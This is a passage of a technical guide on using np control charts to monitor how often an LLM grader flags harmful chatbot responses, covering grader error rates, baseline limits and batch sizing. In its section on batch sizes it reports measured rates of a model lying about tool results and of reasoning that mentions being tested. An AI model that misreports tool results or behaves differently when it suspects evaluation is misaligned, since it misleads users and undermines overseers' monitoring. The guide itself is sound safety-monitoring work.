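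One solution is to rescore a whole batch from the baseline period. If 10,000 old responses that once produced 15 flags now produce 20, the increase cannot come from a change in traffic, and people can read the outputs whose verdicts changed. A few verdicts may flip by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that a grader that scored 600 replies twice gave 98.5% of them the same label both times. The operator should rescore the batch several times during the baseline period to learn how many flips are normal. Rescoring it daily doubles the cost of grading. A smaller set of borderline safe outputs would be cheaper, but it would not give the grader's specificity on ordinary traffic.

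Regrading stored outputs also doesn't test how the grader handles new material. If the current model writes in a style that causes grading errors, the stored outputs will still get the same scores as before.

### Having people check fresh outputs

People should therefore also check a random sample of flagged and unflagged outputs from each batch, without knowing the grader's verdict. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which wrong suggestions from an AI system roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

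With about 15 flags a day, people can read all of them and tell apart two of the cases that look alike on the chart. If real harm has doubled, about 52% of the flagged outputs will be harmful, but if specificity has fallen, only about 26% will be. The operator could also plot only the flags that people confirm. The expected count would then be 5.4, and a change in the grader's specificity would no longer affect it. However, the reviewers would become part of the grader, so they would have to apply the policy the same way from month to month.

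Reading flagged responses cannot reveal a fall in the grader's sensitivity. In the table's last row, 35% of flags are still truly harmful, because the extra harm is all among the unflagged responses. At baseline, about one unflagged response in 16,600 is harmful, so a team that read 200 random ones a day would find a harmful one roughly every 12 weeks. After the change in the last row, it would find one about every eight days. The operator can find harmful responses more often by also checking those that look risky, such as those that a second, stricter grader flags. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise analysing such high-risk samples separately from the random one.

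### Charting disagreement

The operator can also chart the results of human checks. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose this for AI systems that write clinical text. Clinicians would audit a sample of cases, and a CUSUM, a chart that adds up small excesses over time, would track how often they disagreed with the AI judge. If the chart crossed its threshold, the team would review the clinical system, the judge, the rubric and the mix of cases, since a change in any of them can increase disagreement. If the judge also blocks unsafe outputs, the team should verify a fallback before switching the judge off.

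The proposal includes no trial or suggested limits, and it doesn't specify what to count. A single disagreement rate would mix false flags with misses, and in the running example most disagreements would be false flags.

An operator could instead chart false flags on a second np-chart. Suppose reviewers check 100 randomly chosen flags a week. At baseline, they would reject about 65, with three-sigma limits at about 51 and 79. A doubling of real harm would lower the expected number of rejections to about 48, whereas the fall in specificity would raise it to about 74. Because 74 is within the limits, the chart could take several weeks to signal the fall in specificity. Misses need a separate record and will usually be too rare for weekly limits to be useful.

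### Correcting the flag rate

An operator that knows the grader's error rates can solve the flag-rate formula for the true rate:

θ = (flag rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders. In the example, (0.00154 − 0.001) / 0.899 gives back 0.0006.

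The correction works poorly on a single batch. Ten flags in 10,000 responses give an estimated harm rate of zero, and eight flags give −22 per 100,000, which is impossible. With an expected count of 15.4, the estimate would be negative on about 6% of days.

The operator also has to estimate the error rates from outputs that people have labelled, which is a bigger problem. At a specificity of 99.9%, the grader should flag one in 1,000 labelled safe outputs on average, but it could easily flag none or two in a sample of that size. The corrected rate is 171 per 100,000 if it flags none and −51 per 100,000 if it flags two. The operator would need about 100,000 labelled safe outputs to estimate the false-flag rate with a standard error of 10 per 100,000.

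Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate. Relabelled for a harm grader, it is

Var(θ) = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

where f is the flag rate among n graded outputs, s is the sensitivity and c the specificity, and people have labelled m₀ safe outputs and m₁ harmful ones. When harm is rare, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is almost 1. With equal numbers of safe and harmful labels, uncertainty about specificity contributes some 30,000 times as much variance in the example as uncertainty about sensitivity.

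Fiedler recommends checking J before trusting a corrected estimate, because its variance grows as 1/J². Fiedler also cites earlier work showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. Checking J is necessary but not enough when harm is rare. The example grader's J of 0.899 looks excellent, but the correction is still unstable.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a tolerance α when most of the labels come from an imperfect judge. People label a small calibration set, which is used to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-flag rate. The method then puts α into the flag-rate formula to find the flag rate a model would have if its failure rate were exactly α. A model passes if its observed flag rate is below that figure by more than a margin, which grows with the uncertainty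 in both the judge's error rates and the flag rate.

The method controlled the risk of certifying an unsafe model, both in a simulation with a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, and in tests on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses. Whether it certified more of the safe models than a test using only the human labels depended on the quality of the judge. A version given the judge's exact error rates did better, and Feng and colleagues call the difference the "oracle gap".

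A tolerance of 25% is far above 60 per 100,000. Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and they derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. With a true rate and tolerance both near 60 per 100,000 and a sensitivity of 90%, that condition requires a specificity of about 99.96%. The grader in the example is below this, at 99.9%, so a test using only the human labels would be more powerful.

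The operator can plot the raw count without correcting it. If the error rates are constant, the correction subtracts one constant from the count and divides by another. The limits change in the same way, so the chart would signal on the same days. The operator can use the human reviews to estimate real harm separately. If reviewers confirm 35% of 154 flags per 100,000 responses, at least 54 responses per 100,000 are harmful, and this estimate doesn't require knowing the specificity.

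## Calculating the control limits from a baseline period

After fixing the unit, the sampling method and the grader, the operator can estimate the baseline rate p0 from past batches and calculate the control limits.

### Collecting the batches and estimating p0

Montgomery (2012), in *Introduction to Statistical Quality Control*, calls 20 to 25 samples typical for a baseline. That advice concerns charts of measurements, such as the width of a part, and 20 batches are rather few when flags are rare. The batches should also cover the conditions expected during monitoring, as JMP's *Your control chart might be hiding a process shift right now* recommends. For a chatbot, the baseline should cover whole weeks, since weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic. JMP advises against waiting a year to capture seasonal effects, which the operator can correct for later.

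The estimate pools all the batches. SAS's *Constructing Charts for Number Nonconforming (np Charts)* divides the total number of failures by the total number of items, which for m batches of n responses is

p0 = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₘ) / (m × n)

where Xᵢ is the number of flags in batch i. In the running example, 20 batches of 10,000 responses with 120 flags between them give 120/200,000, or 60 per 100,000.

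The operator then calculates trial limits from this estimate and checks the baseline batches against them. If a batch falls outside the limits, the operator looks for a cause, such as a faulty system prompt that was live only that day or a grader that ran with the wrong policy text. If the operator finds a cause, they remove the batch, recalculate p0 and the limits, and check the remaining batches again. They repeat this until no batch outside the limits has a known cause.

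Sources differ on whether to remove a sample outside the trial limits when no cause is found. *Synthetic Phase II Shewhart-type Attributes Control Charts When Process Parameters are Estimated* (Castagliola, Wu and colleagues, 2013) quotes a procedure that removes any such sample. Montgomery allows either removing or keeping it. The lecture slides *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* (2020) restrict removal to points with a known cause. JMP explains that unexplained variation is part of the process, so removing it makes the limits too narrow.

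The stricter rule, which removes a batch only when a cause has been found, is better for rare flags because a single batch can move the limits. Suppose one of the 20 baseline batches had 15 flags and no known cause. With that batch included, the centre line is 6 and the chart signals at 14 flags. Without it, the remaining 105 flags in 19 batches give a centre line of 5.5, and the chart signals at 13. If the true expected count is 6, deleting the batch shortens the average time between false alarms from 276 batches to 114. Even when nothing is wrong, about 7% of 20-batch baselines will contain a count of 14 or more.

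A textbook chapter also titled *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* adds the condition that a point with a known cause should be removed from the baseline only if the user can prevent the cause from recurring. An operator can stop a misconfigured grader from running again but can't stop people from sharing new jailbreaks. Small bursts of attacks that happen every few weeks therefore belong in the baseline.

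*An overview of phase i analysis for process improvement and monitoring* (Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues, 2014) includes choosing a suitable statistical model among the purposes of the baseline phase. The operator should therefore check that the baseline counts vary about as much as the binomial distribution predicts before relying on the limits below. The operator then records p0, the limits and any batches it removed, and keeps the limits fixed until it has a documented reason to reset them.

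### The three-sigma limits in the running example

With n = 10,000 and p0 = 0.0006, the calculation is

expected count = 10,000 × 0.0006 = 6

standard deviation = √(6 × 0.9994) = 2.45

upper limit = 6 + 3 × 2.45 = 13.35

lower limit = 6 − 3 × 2.45 = −1.35

Counts are whole numbers, so an upper limit of 13.35 makes 14 the trigger, the lowest count that produces a signal. SAS's formula replaces a negative lower limit with zero, and no count can fall below zero, so the chart has no working lower limit.

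If counts followed the normal distribution, the chance of exceeding the upper limit would be 0.00135, or one batch in 741. The exact binomial chance of 14 or more flags is 0.0036, or one batch in 276, because the binomial distribution has a longer tail of high counts. An operator who plots one batch a day would get about 1.3 false alarms a year instead of one every two years.

This problem can occur even when the usual rule of thumb is met. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* (2008) treats the standard formulas as valid when the expected count is at least 5, which the running example satisfies. Argoti and Carrión García (2019), in *A heuristic method for obtaining quasi ARL-unbiased p-Charts*, found that even an expected count above 10 is not enough. For a process with a 5% failure rate and samples of 244, which give an expected count of 12.2, the chance of a false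 alarm was 0.0029 on the high side, about twice the intended 0.00135, and only 0.00005 on the low side.

### Exact binomial limits

Software can work out the binomial probabilities directly, so the operator has no need of the normal approximation. It chooses the highest false-alarm chance it will accept, α, and takes as its trigger the smallest count c for which

P(X ≥ c) ≤ α

In Excel, 1 − BINOM.DIST(c − 1, 10000, 0.0006, TRUE) gives the probability on the left.

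| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm per batch | Average batches between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0201 | 50 |
| 13 | 0.0088 | 114 |
| 14 | 0.0036 | 276 |
| 15 | 0.0014 | 717 |
| 16 | 0.0005 | 1,970 |

Raising the trigger by one flag more than halves the chance of a false alarm. A trigger of 14 flags gives one false alarm in 276 batches, and a trigger of 15 gives one in 717. Because the trigger must be a whole number, a simple trigger cannot match the traditional figure of one in 370.

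The result also depends on how the operator divides α between the two sides. The conventional total of 0.0027 allows 0.00135 for each side. When there is no lower limit, Fallah Nezhad, Jafarian-Namin and Faraz (2019), in *Expanded Fraction Defective Chart using Cornish-Fisher Terms with Adjusted Control Limits*, give the whole allowance to the upper side. With 0.0027 on the upper side, the trigger in the running example is 15. An operator who insisted on 0.00135 would need a trigger of 16, because the chance of 15 or more flags is 0.0014. That excess of 0.00005 is too small to justify the higher trigger.

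Fallah Nezhad and colleagues also use the Cornish–Fisher expansion, which corrects a normal approximation for skewness and doesn't require binomial software. Its first term adds 4(1 − 2p0)/3 to each three-sigma limit. In the running example, this raises the upper limit from 13.35 to 14.68, so the chart again signals at 15 or more flagged outputs.

Small changes in batch size can greatly change the false-alarm rate. Under the three-sigma formula, the trigger is 14 for every batch size from about 9,650 to 10,670. As the batch size increases across that range, the expected count rises from 5.8 to 6.4, and the average interval between false alarms falls from about 380 batches to 160. At slightly larger batch sizes, the trigger moves to 15 and the interval rises to about 390. In an example from Argoti and Carrión García, increasing the sample size from 244 to 245 raised the lower limit from 1.99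 to 2.02. A count of 2 then produced a signal, which made false alarms on the low side more than six times as likely. They advise calculating the average interval between false alarms for any planned sample size and changing the size if the interval falls outside 250 to 450.

### Detecting a fall in flags

A low count can result from a broken grader, or from a logging change that drops the conversations that produce most of the flags. Reynolds mentions a less urgent reason to detect a fall, which is to document an improvement.

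The three-sigma lower limit is above zero only if np0 is greater than 3√(np0(1 − p0)). Squaring both sides and dividing by np0 gives np0 > 9(1 − p0), or

n > 9(1 − p0)/p0

For p0 = 0.0006, the lower limit is above zero only if batches exceed 14,991 outputs, so the operator would need batches of about 15,000. The limit would still be weak at that size, because only a count of zero would fall below it. An unchanged process with an expected count of 9 produces a batch with no flagged outputs about once in 8,000 batches, so the formula requires much stronger evidence to signal a low count than a high one.

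Exact limits allow a lower limit at a smaller sample size. If the operator accepts a false-alarm chance of 0.00135 on the low side, zero flags can produce a signal once the probability of getting none, 0.9994ⁿ, falls to that level, at about 11,000 responses. Argoti and Carrión García got a similar reduction with a different correction, which gave a lower limit from a sample size of 97 instead of 174 at a 5% failure rate.

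### Why a small fall can take longer to signal than a false alarm

Even an np-chart with a lower limit can be slow to detect a fall in the failure rate. Morais, Wittenberg and Cruz (2022) showed in *The np-Chart with 3-σ Limits and the ARL-Unbiased np-Chart Revisited* that when p0 is small, the average run length of a three-sigma np-chart is longest at a failure rate somewhat below p0. If the rate drops to that level, the chart takes longer on average to signal the change than it would have taken to give a false alarm at p0.

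Morais (2016), in *An ARL-unbiased np-chart*, gives a worked case with samples of 1,267 and a baseline rate of 1%. The chart signals at counts below 3 or above 23 and gives a false alarm every 328 samples on average. If the rate falls by about 11%, the average wait for a signal rises to 650 samples. This happens because most of the false alarms come from high counts, and a small fall in the rate removes many of these signals but adds only a few from low counts.

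The problem is worse in the running example because the chart has no lower limit. With a trigger of 14, the average run lengthens from 276 batches to about 1,400 when the expected count falls from 6 to 5. If the expected count falls to 3, half its original value, the average run is about 300,000 batches, or about 800 years.

Morais corrects this with a randomised chart, which always signals beyond its limits and sometimes signals at them. When a count equals one of the limits, software draws a random number and signals with a set probability, γ_L at the lower limit and γ_U at the upper. Morais chooses these probabilities to satisfy two conditions. The first is that the total chance of a false alarm equals α exactly, which whole-number limits alone cannot achieve. The second puts the longest average run at p0, so that a change in either direction makes a signal more likely. If φ(x) is the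 chance of a signal at count x, the conditions are

E[φ(X)] = α

E[X × φ(X)] = α × np0

where both averages assume an unchanged process. The second equation follows from setting the slope of the signal probability to zero at p0.

Solving these equations for the running example with α = 0.0027 gives limits of 0 and 15. The chart signals on every day with 16 or more flags, on 59% of days with exactly 15, and on 68% of days with none. It gives a false alarm every 370 batches on average. If the expected count falls to 5, the chart takes about 210 batches on average to signal, while the ordinary chart takes about 1,400.

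The random draw is hard to defend to the people who use the chart. In one of Morais's simulations, with 70 samples, the chart gave one false alarm and one valid signal, and both came from the draw. Engineers will probably stop trusting the method if they learn that 15 flags led to an investigation in March but not in June only because the random numbers differed.

A fixed rule can do almost as well here. Morais reproduces formulas that Ryan and Schwertman fitted in 1997 for failure rates up to 3%:

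lower limit = 2.9529 + 1.01956np0 − 3.2729√np0

upper limit = 0.6195 + 1.00523np0 + 2.983√np0

For an expected count of 6, the calculated control limits are 1.05 and 13.96. With these rounded to 1 and 14, the chart signals when a batch has no flags or at least 15. It gives a false alarm every 258 batches on average. The average number of batches before a signal is highest at an expected count of 6.05, which is within 1% of the baseline. If the flag rate halves, the chart takes about 20 batches on average to signal. If the grader stops flagging anything, the chart signals on the first full day.

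This rule seems the best choice for the running example, although most of its false alarms will be days with no flags. Those are easy to investigate, because the operator can give the grader a few known violations and see whether it flags them. Two such days in a row would happen by chance only about once in 160,000 days.

The rounding works unusually well at an expected count of 6 but may not at other counts. For failure rates of 1%, Argoti and Carrión García found that Ryan and Schwertman's formulas usually removed most of the bias, but half of the charts where they did gave false alarms more often than once in 242 samples. An operator with a different batch size or baseline rate should recalculate the exact probabilities.

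### The error from a short baseline

The calculations so far take p0 as known, but it has to be estimated from the baseline, and 20 batches give only about 120 flags. The standard deviation of that total is about √120, or 11 flags, so the estimate of p0 has a standard error of about 9%. The three-sigma trigger would be 12 if the baseline total were two standard deviations low, at 98 flags, and 16 if it were two standard deviations high, at 142.

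Suppose many operators ran identical models with a true expected count of 6, and each collected its own 20-batch baseline. Their three-sigma charts would differ as follows:

| Flags in the baseline | Trigger | Share of operators | True average batches between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 or fewer | 12 or lower | 6% | 50 or fewer |
| 104–115 | 13 | 28% | 114 |
| 116–128 | 14 | 44% | 276 |
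| 129–140 | 15 | 18% | 717 |
| 141 or more | 16 or higher | 3% | 1,970 or more |

Fewer than half would get the trigger that the true rate implies. About a third would get at least one false alarm every 114 batches on average, and they could not tell from the baseline that their limits were too low. The few with a trigger of 16 would rarely get false alarms but would be slow to detect a real rise.

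Averaging over all these operators hides the problem because a few very long intervals outweigh many short ones. The mean interval is about 360 batches, longer than the 276 that a perfectly known p0 would give. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* notes that, for control charts in general, estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases. It distinguishes the average over all possible baselines from the conditional average run length, which is the average for the chart that one particular baseline produced. The conditional figure is the relevant one for an operator, who has only one chart.

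To keep the three-sigma trigger at 14 even when the estimate is two standard errors low, the operator would need more than 3,000 baseline flags, or over 500 batches, which is impractical to wait for. But the precision of the p0 estimate depends on the total number of flags, not the number of days. If the operator has stored its traffic, it can grade extra responses from the same baseline period and keep the monitoring batches at 10,000. Grading 50,000 responses from each of 28 days would give about 840 flags and cut the standard error to 3.5% of the estimate, provided the responses are independent.

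How useful a longer baseline is also depends on the consequences of mistakes. Lee, Khoo and colleagues (2020), in *Economic-statistical design of synthetic np chart with estimated process parameter*, estimated the hourly cost of running a variant of the np-chart that waits for a second extreme count before signalling. In most of their cases, the chart needed more than 250 baseline samples to meet a very demanding target, a cost within 0.01% of the cost with a known failure rate. In one typical case, the cost was about 6% higher than with a known rate when the baseline had 20 samples, and less than 1% higher when it had 100. The costs came from a model of a factory, where a missed change means scrap and repairs, so the percentages don't carry over to harmful responses, but they suggest that the first hundred or so batches bring most of the benefit.

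### Adjusting the limits for a short baseline

An operator that cannot collect more data can widen the limits to allow for error in the baseline estimate. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) gives a general method for choosing limits that reach a target run length with a stated probability, rather than on average. In one of its examples, the average run before a false alarm is at least 100 for 90% of possible baselines.

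Faraz, Heuchenne and Saniga (2017), in *The np Chart with Guaranteed In-control Average Run Lengths*, applied the method to np-charts, and Fallah Nezhad and colleagues later combined it with the Cornish–Fisher correction. The procedure uses the bootstrap, which estimates the error in a statistic by simulating new data from the data already collected:

1. Estimate p0 from the real baseline.
2. Simulate a new baseline total from a binomial distribution with m × n responses and that estimate of p0.
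3. Calculate the limits that the simulated baseline would give.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times. Fallah Nezhad and colleagues used 500 repetitions.
5. Sort the simulated upper limits and use the 90th percentile. If there is a lower limit, use the 10th percentile of the simulated lower limits.

With 120 flags in 20 batches and exact limits at α = 0.0027, this raises the trigger in the running example from 15 to 16. It helps most when the baseline had unusually few flags. If the 20 batches happened to contain only 98 flags, the trigger would be 14, whereas the three-sigma formula would give 12. If the true expected count is 6 per batch, a trigger of 14 would produce a false alarm every 276 batches on average, compared with every 50 for a trigger of 12.

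The adjustment often makes false alarms rarer than intended, because it can raise the trigger only by whole flags. Fallah Nezhad and colleagues simulated charts with samples of 100 and a failure rate of 5%, for an expected count of 5. With 50 baseline samples and a target of 370 samples between false alarms, the adjusted charts averaged about 2,450. The higher trigger also makes the charts slower to detect real increases.

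Faraz and colleagues found that adjusting the limits is not always necessary, and it probably isn't in the running example. If each operator in the table had used exact limits with α = 0.0027, about 94% of them would have had a trigger of 14 or higher, and therefore a true interval between false alarms of at least 276 batches, compared with 66% under the three-sigma formula. An operator that can accept a false alarm every nine months gets most of the protection it needs by switching to exact limits, and can keep the bootstrap for cases where false alarms are especially disruptive.

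A newly launched product has no baseline to adjust. Castagliola and colleagues mention Q-charts, which update their estimates as data arrive and can start almost immediately. They caution that the method assumes the process is stable from the start, which is unrealistic for a new process, and that it plots transformed values instead of counts. The transformation can hide real shifts. A new chatbot is unlikely to have a stable flag rate in its first weeks, while users are still arriving and the operator is editing the system prompt. During that time, people can review the flagged responses directly while the operator collects batches for the baseline.

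## Choosing the batch size and working out the delay

The running example has so far used a batch size of 10,000. An operator setting up a real chart has to choose the size, which affects how quickly the chart detects a rise in flagged outputs, how often it gives a false alarm and how much grading it needs.

### Batch sizes for measured flag rates

The table uses flag rates that Williams and colleagues measured in real GPT-5.4 traffic. The batch size listed for each category is 6 divided by its flag rate, so the expected number of flags per batch is 6.

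| Category | Flags per 100,000 responses | Batch size for 6 expected flags | Expected flags in a batch of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 1,900 | 32.2 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 5,400 | 11.0 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 9,500 | 6.3 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 15,400 | 3.9 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 43,800 | 1.4 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 162,000 | 0.4 |
| Evaluation awareness | 2.2 | 273,000 | 0.2 |

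"Evaluation awareness" means the model's reasoning mentions being in a test. All the rates come from OpenAI's graders, run on a filtered subset of ChatGPT traffic, so they are only a rough guide for other operators, who should measure their own.

The required batch size is inversely proportional to the flag rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes the same relationship for measuring the rate of a rare failure to a fixed relative precision. Directly measuring a rate near one failure in 100,000 can take hundreds of thousands of labelled responses.

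The expected number of flagged outputs in a batch matters more than the rate. The course notes *Control Charts for Attributes* warn that charts of fault counts become ineffective below about 1,000 defects per million, or 100 per 100,000, which would rule out the running example. But a factory may inspect only 50 or 100 items at a time, while a chatbot operator can grade thousands of responses a day and so expect a higher count at the same rate.

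Combining categories also raises the expected count. The 11 kinds of disallowed content together produce at most 311.5 flags per 100,000 responses, or about 31 in a batch of 10,000. But a tenfold rise in self-harm flags would add only about 3 flags per batch, so the combined chart would take about two months on average to signal. A separate daily chart for self-harm would signal at 3 flags and detect the same rise in one or two days.

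### The chance of a signal after a rise

Suppose the flag rate rises from p0 to p1 and stays there. If the chart signals at c or more flags, the chance of a signal from each new batch is

q = P(X ≥ c), where X is binomial with batch size n and rate p1

and the average wait is 1/q batches. This is the false-alarm calculation with p1 in place of p0. In the running example, a doubling raises the expected count from 6 to 12. The chance of 14 or more flags is then about 32%, so the average wait is 3.1 batches.

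| Rise in the flag rate | New expected count | Average batches to a signal, trigger of 14 | Average batches to a signal, trigger of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 6 | 276 | 717 |
| 1.25-fold | 7.5 | 46 | 97 |
| 1.5-fold | 9 | 13.5 | 24 |
| 2-fold | 12 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 3-fold | 18 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Raising the trigger from 14 to 15 adds little delay in detecting a tripling of the flag rate, but it nearly doubles the average wait to detect a 1.5-fold rise. Individual waits vary widely around these averages. With a trigger of 14, about 7% of doublings go undetected for more than a week, and 10% of 1.5-fold rises go undetected for more than a month.

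These figures assume that the operator knows p0 and that the rise begins at the start of a batch. SigmaXL's *Attribute P ARL*, a calculator that uses the same method, makes both assumptions. Real changes can begin at any time of day, and *Sample size and the Binomial CUSUM Control Chart* (2001) allows for this by letting the shift occur anywhere within a sample. In the running example, if a doubling is equally likely to begin at any time of day, the average wait rises slightly, from 3.1 days to about 3.3, plus the time the grader needs.

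Some of the changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were large enough to detect quickly with a daily batch of 10,000 outputs. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of "lying about tools", in which the model misstates or invents a tool's results, rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000. With three-sigma limits set at the earlier rate, the chart would have had about a 92% chance of signalling on the first full day. Hate rose from 17.8 to 39.0, which would have taken about 5 days on average to detect. Harassment rose from 56.0 to 63.4, which would have taken about 75 days. If the harassment rate had not changed, the chart would have given a false alarm every 194 days on average. An operator may reasonably decide that a 13% rise does not justify a larger batch.

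An operator who wants to detect a given rise in the first batch can estimate the size from a formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*. With three-sigma limits, it becomes

n ≥ [(3√(p0(1 − p0)) + z√(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0)]²

where z is 1.28 for a 90% chance of detection. A doubling from 60 per 100,000 requires about 38,600 responses, and a 1.5-fold rise requires about 139,000. The formula uses a normal approximation, so the operator should check the result with exact binomial probabilities. For the doubling, they also give a chance of about 90%.

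### Batches of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000

At a baseline of 60 flags per 100,000 responses, the three-sigma limits depend heavily on the batch size. With batches of 100,000 responses, the expected count is 60 and the limits are about 37 and 83. Because the lower limit is above zero, the chart can also detect a drop in the flag rate.

| Batch size | Signals at | Batches between false alarms | Batches to detect a doubling | Outputs between false alarms | Outputs to detect a doubling |
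|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 or more | 43 | 8.3 | 43,000 | 8,300 |
| 10,000 | 14 or more | 276 | 3.1 | 2.8 million | 31,000 |
| 100,000 | 36 or fewer, 84 or more | 394 | 1.0 | 39 million | 100,000 |

If delay is measured in batches, the largest size looks best because it detects a doubling at once, but each batch requires 100 times as much grading as a batch of 1,000. If delay is measured in outputs, the smallest size, 1,000, detects a doubling soonest, but it also gives a false alarm every 43,000 outputs. An operator who grades 10,000 outputs a day in batches of 1,000 would get a false alarm about every four days.

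For this reason, Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, measured delay by the number of patients seen. They used a chart of proportions with extra rules for runs of high or low points. For an event with a 1% baseline rate, increasing the sample from 30 patients to 200 lengthened the interval between false alarms from 840 patients to 14,400. It also lengthened the delay in detecting a rise to 3%, but by much less, from 150 patients to 600.

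A fairer comparison adjusts the trigger so that each batch size gives about the same number of false alarms per output:

| Batch size | Trigger | Outputs between false alarms | Outputs to detect a 1.5-fold rise | Outputs to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.5 million | 430,000 | 130,000 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 2.8 million | 135,000 | 31,000 |
| 100,000 | 75 | 2.9 million | 105,000 | 100,000 |

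The smallest batch is now the slowest for both rises. Each small batch contains too little evidence of a rise, and the chart doesn't carry that evidence over to the next batch. The batch of 10,000 is best for a doubling, while the batch of 100,000 is slightly better for a 1.5-fold rise.

Large batches can also hide a brief rise in the flag rate. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, advise against aggregating data too much because it loses information. Suppose the flag rate quadruples for one day before the operator reverses a bad update. A daily batch of 10,000 has about a 99% chance of signalling. If the operator pools ten days into one batch of 100,000, the expected count rises only from 60 to 78, and the three-sigma chart has about a 26% chance of signalling. Large batches also make day-to-day differences in risk more visible,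 which can cause signals that the binomial model does not predict.

False alarms take time to investigate, and Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, warns that engineers who get frequent alerts begin to ignore or disable them. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that had not changed. One common detector, which compares the data's distribution with a reference, gave an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 1.6 days on average with batches of 200, and on none with batches of 300. It used the same alarm threshold at every batch size. An np-chart's limits change with the batch size, so it should not fail so badly. The interval between its false alarms still varies considerably with n, however, as Morais and colleagues also found.

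### Extra harm before the signal

The chart samples only part of the traffic, but a rise affects all of it. If users receive T responses a day and the operator plots one batch a day, the expected number of extra flagged responses before a signal is

T × (p1 − p0) × average days to a signal

This figure counts the responses the grader would have flagged if it had been run on all the traffic, so the true harm also depends on the grader's errors. The table gives results per million daily responses, using three-sigma limits and a baseline of 60 flags per 100,000 responses.

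| Rise in the flag rate | Grading 10,000 a day | Grading 20,000 a day | Grading 100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 6,900 | 4,600 | 900 |
| 1.5-fold | 4,100 | 2,100 | 400 |
| 2-fold | 1,900 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 3-fold | 1,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

With 10,000 gradings a day, a 1.25-fold rise causes about five times as much extra harm before detection as a tripling does. The tripling causes more harm per day, but it is detected sooner. An operator who plans only for large rises will therefore underestimate the harm from moderate ones.

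More grading helps most with moderate rises. After a threefold rise, even 100,000 gradings a day cannot reduce the total below 1,200, because the chart plots no point until the day ends. An operator worried about large, sudden rises would do better to plot more often than to enlarge the daily batch, but would need to choose triggers that account for the extra false alarms from more frequent plotting.

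### Balancing grading cost, delay and false alarms

Chenglong Li's cost model for a factory chart, presented at a 2019 conference, includes the costs of sampling, releasing faulty items, responding to false alarms and finding the cause of a real change. The same costs apply to a deployed language model, although a harmful response is harder to price than a faulty part.

Grading cost is proportional to the batch size. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports about 4 seconds for one call to a language-model judge. At that speed, 10,000 responses take about 11 hours of judge time and 100,000 take about 111 hours. The calls can run in parallel, so this need not delay the result by days, but the operator pays for every call.

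The benefit of extra grading shrinks as the batch grows. Suppose a product sends a million responses a day and its flag rate rises 1.5-fold once every 90 days. If the operator fixed the problem as soon as the chart signalled, increasing the daily batch from 10,000 to 20,000 would take 900,000 more gradings per 90 days and prevent about 2,000 flagged responses, or about 450 gradings for each one prevented. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 would prevent about 1,700 more, at about 4,300 gradings each. With ten times the traffic, each extra grading would prevent ten times as many flagged responses, so a larger product can justify a larger batch even if its flag rate is the same.

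Lowering the trigger shortens the delay without requiring more grading. At 10,000 responses a day, a trigger of 14 instead of 15 cuts the delay in detecting a 1.5-fold rise by about 11 days, but it increases false alarms from about 0.5 to 1.3 a year. A trigger of 14 seems the better choice for detecting rises if an investigation takes a few hours, though 15 is easier to defend if a signal automatically suspends a feature that many people depend on.

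For the running example, a daily batch of 10,000 is reasonable if the operator mainly wants to detect doublings. An operator who needs to detect a 1.5-fold rise within a week should grade at least 20,000 responses a day, which reduces the average wait to about 7 days.

### Rates too low for a fixed batch

If an operator grades 10,000 responses a day and 60 per 100,000 are flagged, a batch with 6 expected flags takes one day to fill. At 10 per 100,000 it takes six days, and the chart needs about 19 days on average to detect a doubling of the flag rate. At 1 per 100,000, each batch takes 60 days and a doubling goes undetected for about six months. An np-chart therefore stops being practical at around 10 flags per 100,000 for an operator grading 10,000 responses a day. An operator who can grade 100,000 a day can monitor rates down to about 1 per 100,000 with the same delays.

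For rarer flags, keeping the daily batch at 10,000 responses gives quicker signals than pooling responses over several days, but more false alarms. At the self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000, the three-sigma trigger is 3 flags. On average, the chart detects a doubling of that rate after about 26 days and gives a false alarm every 156 days. Pooling responses until the expected count reaches 6 would make false alarms very rare, but the chart would take about 51 days to detect the doubling.

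Most points on the daily self-harm chart would also be zero, so they would give little information about the underlying rate. Sheahan and Carroll note that an event's true rate must be at least about 3 per 100,000 for 100,000 samples to have a 95% chance of containing one or more. For a batch of 10,000, the rate must be at least about 30 per 100,000. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* recommends plotting the gaps between events instead, or using a chart that accumulates evidence.

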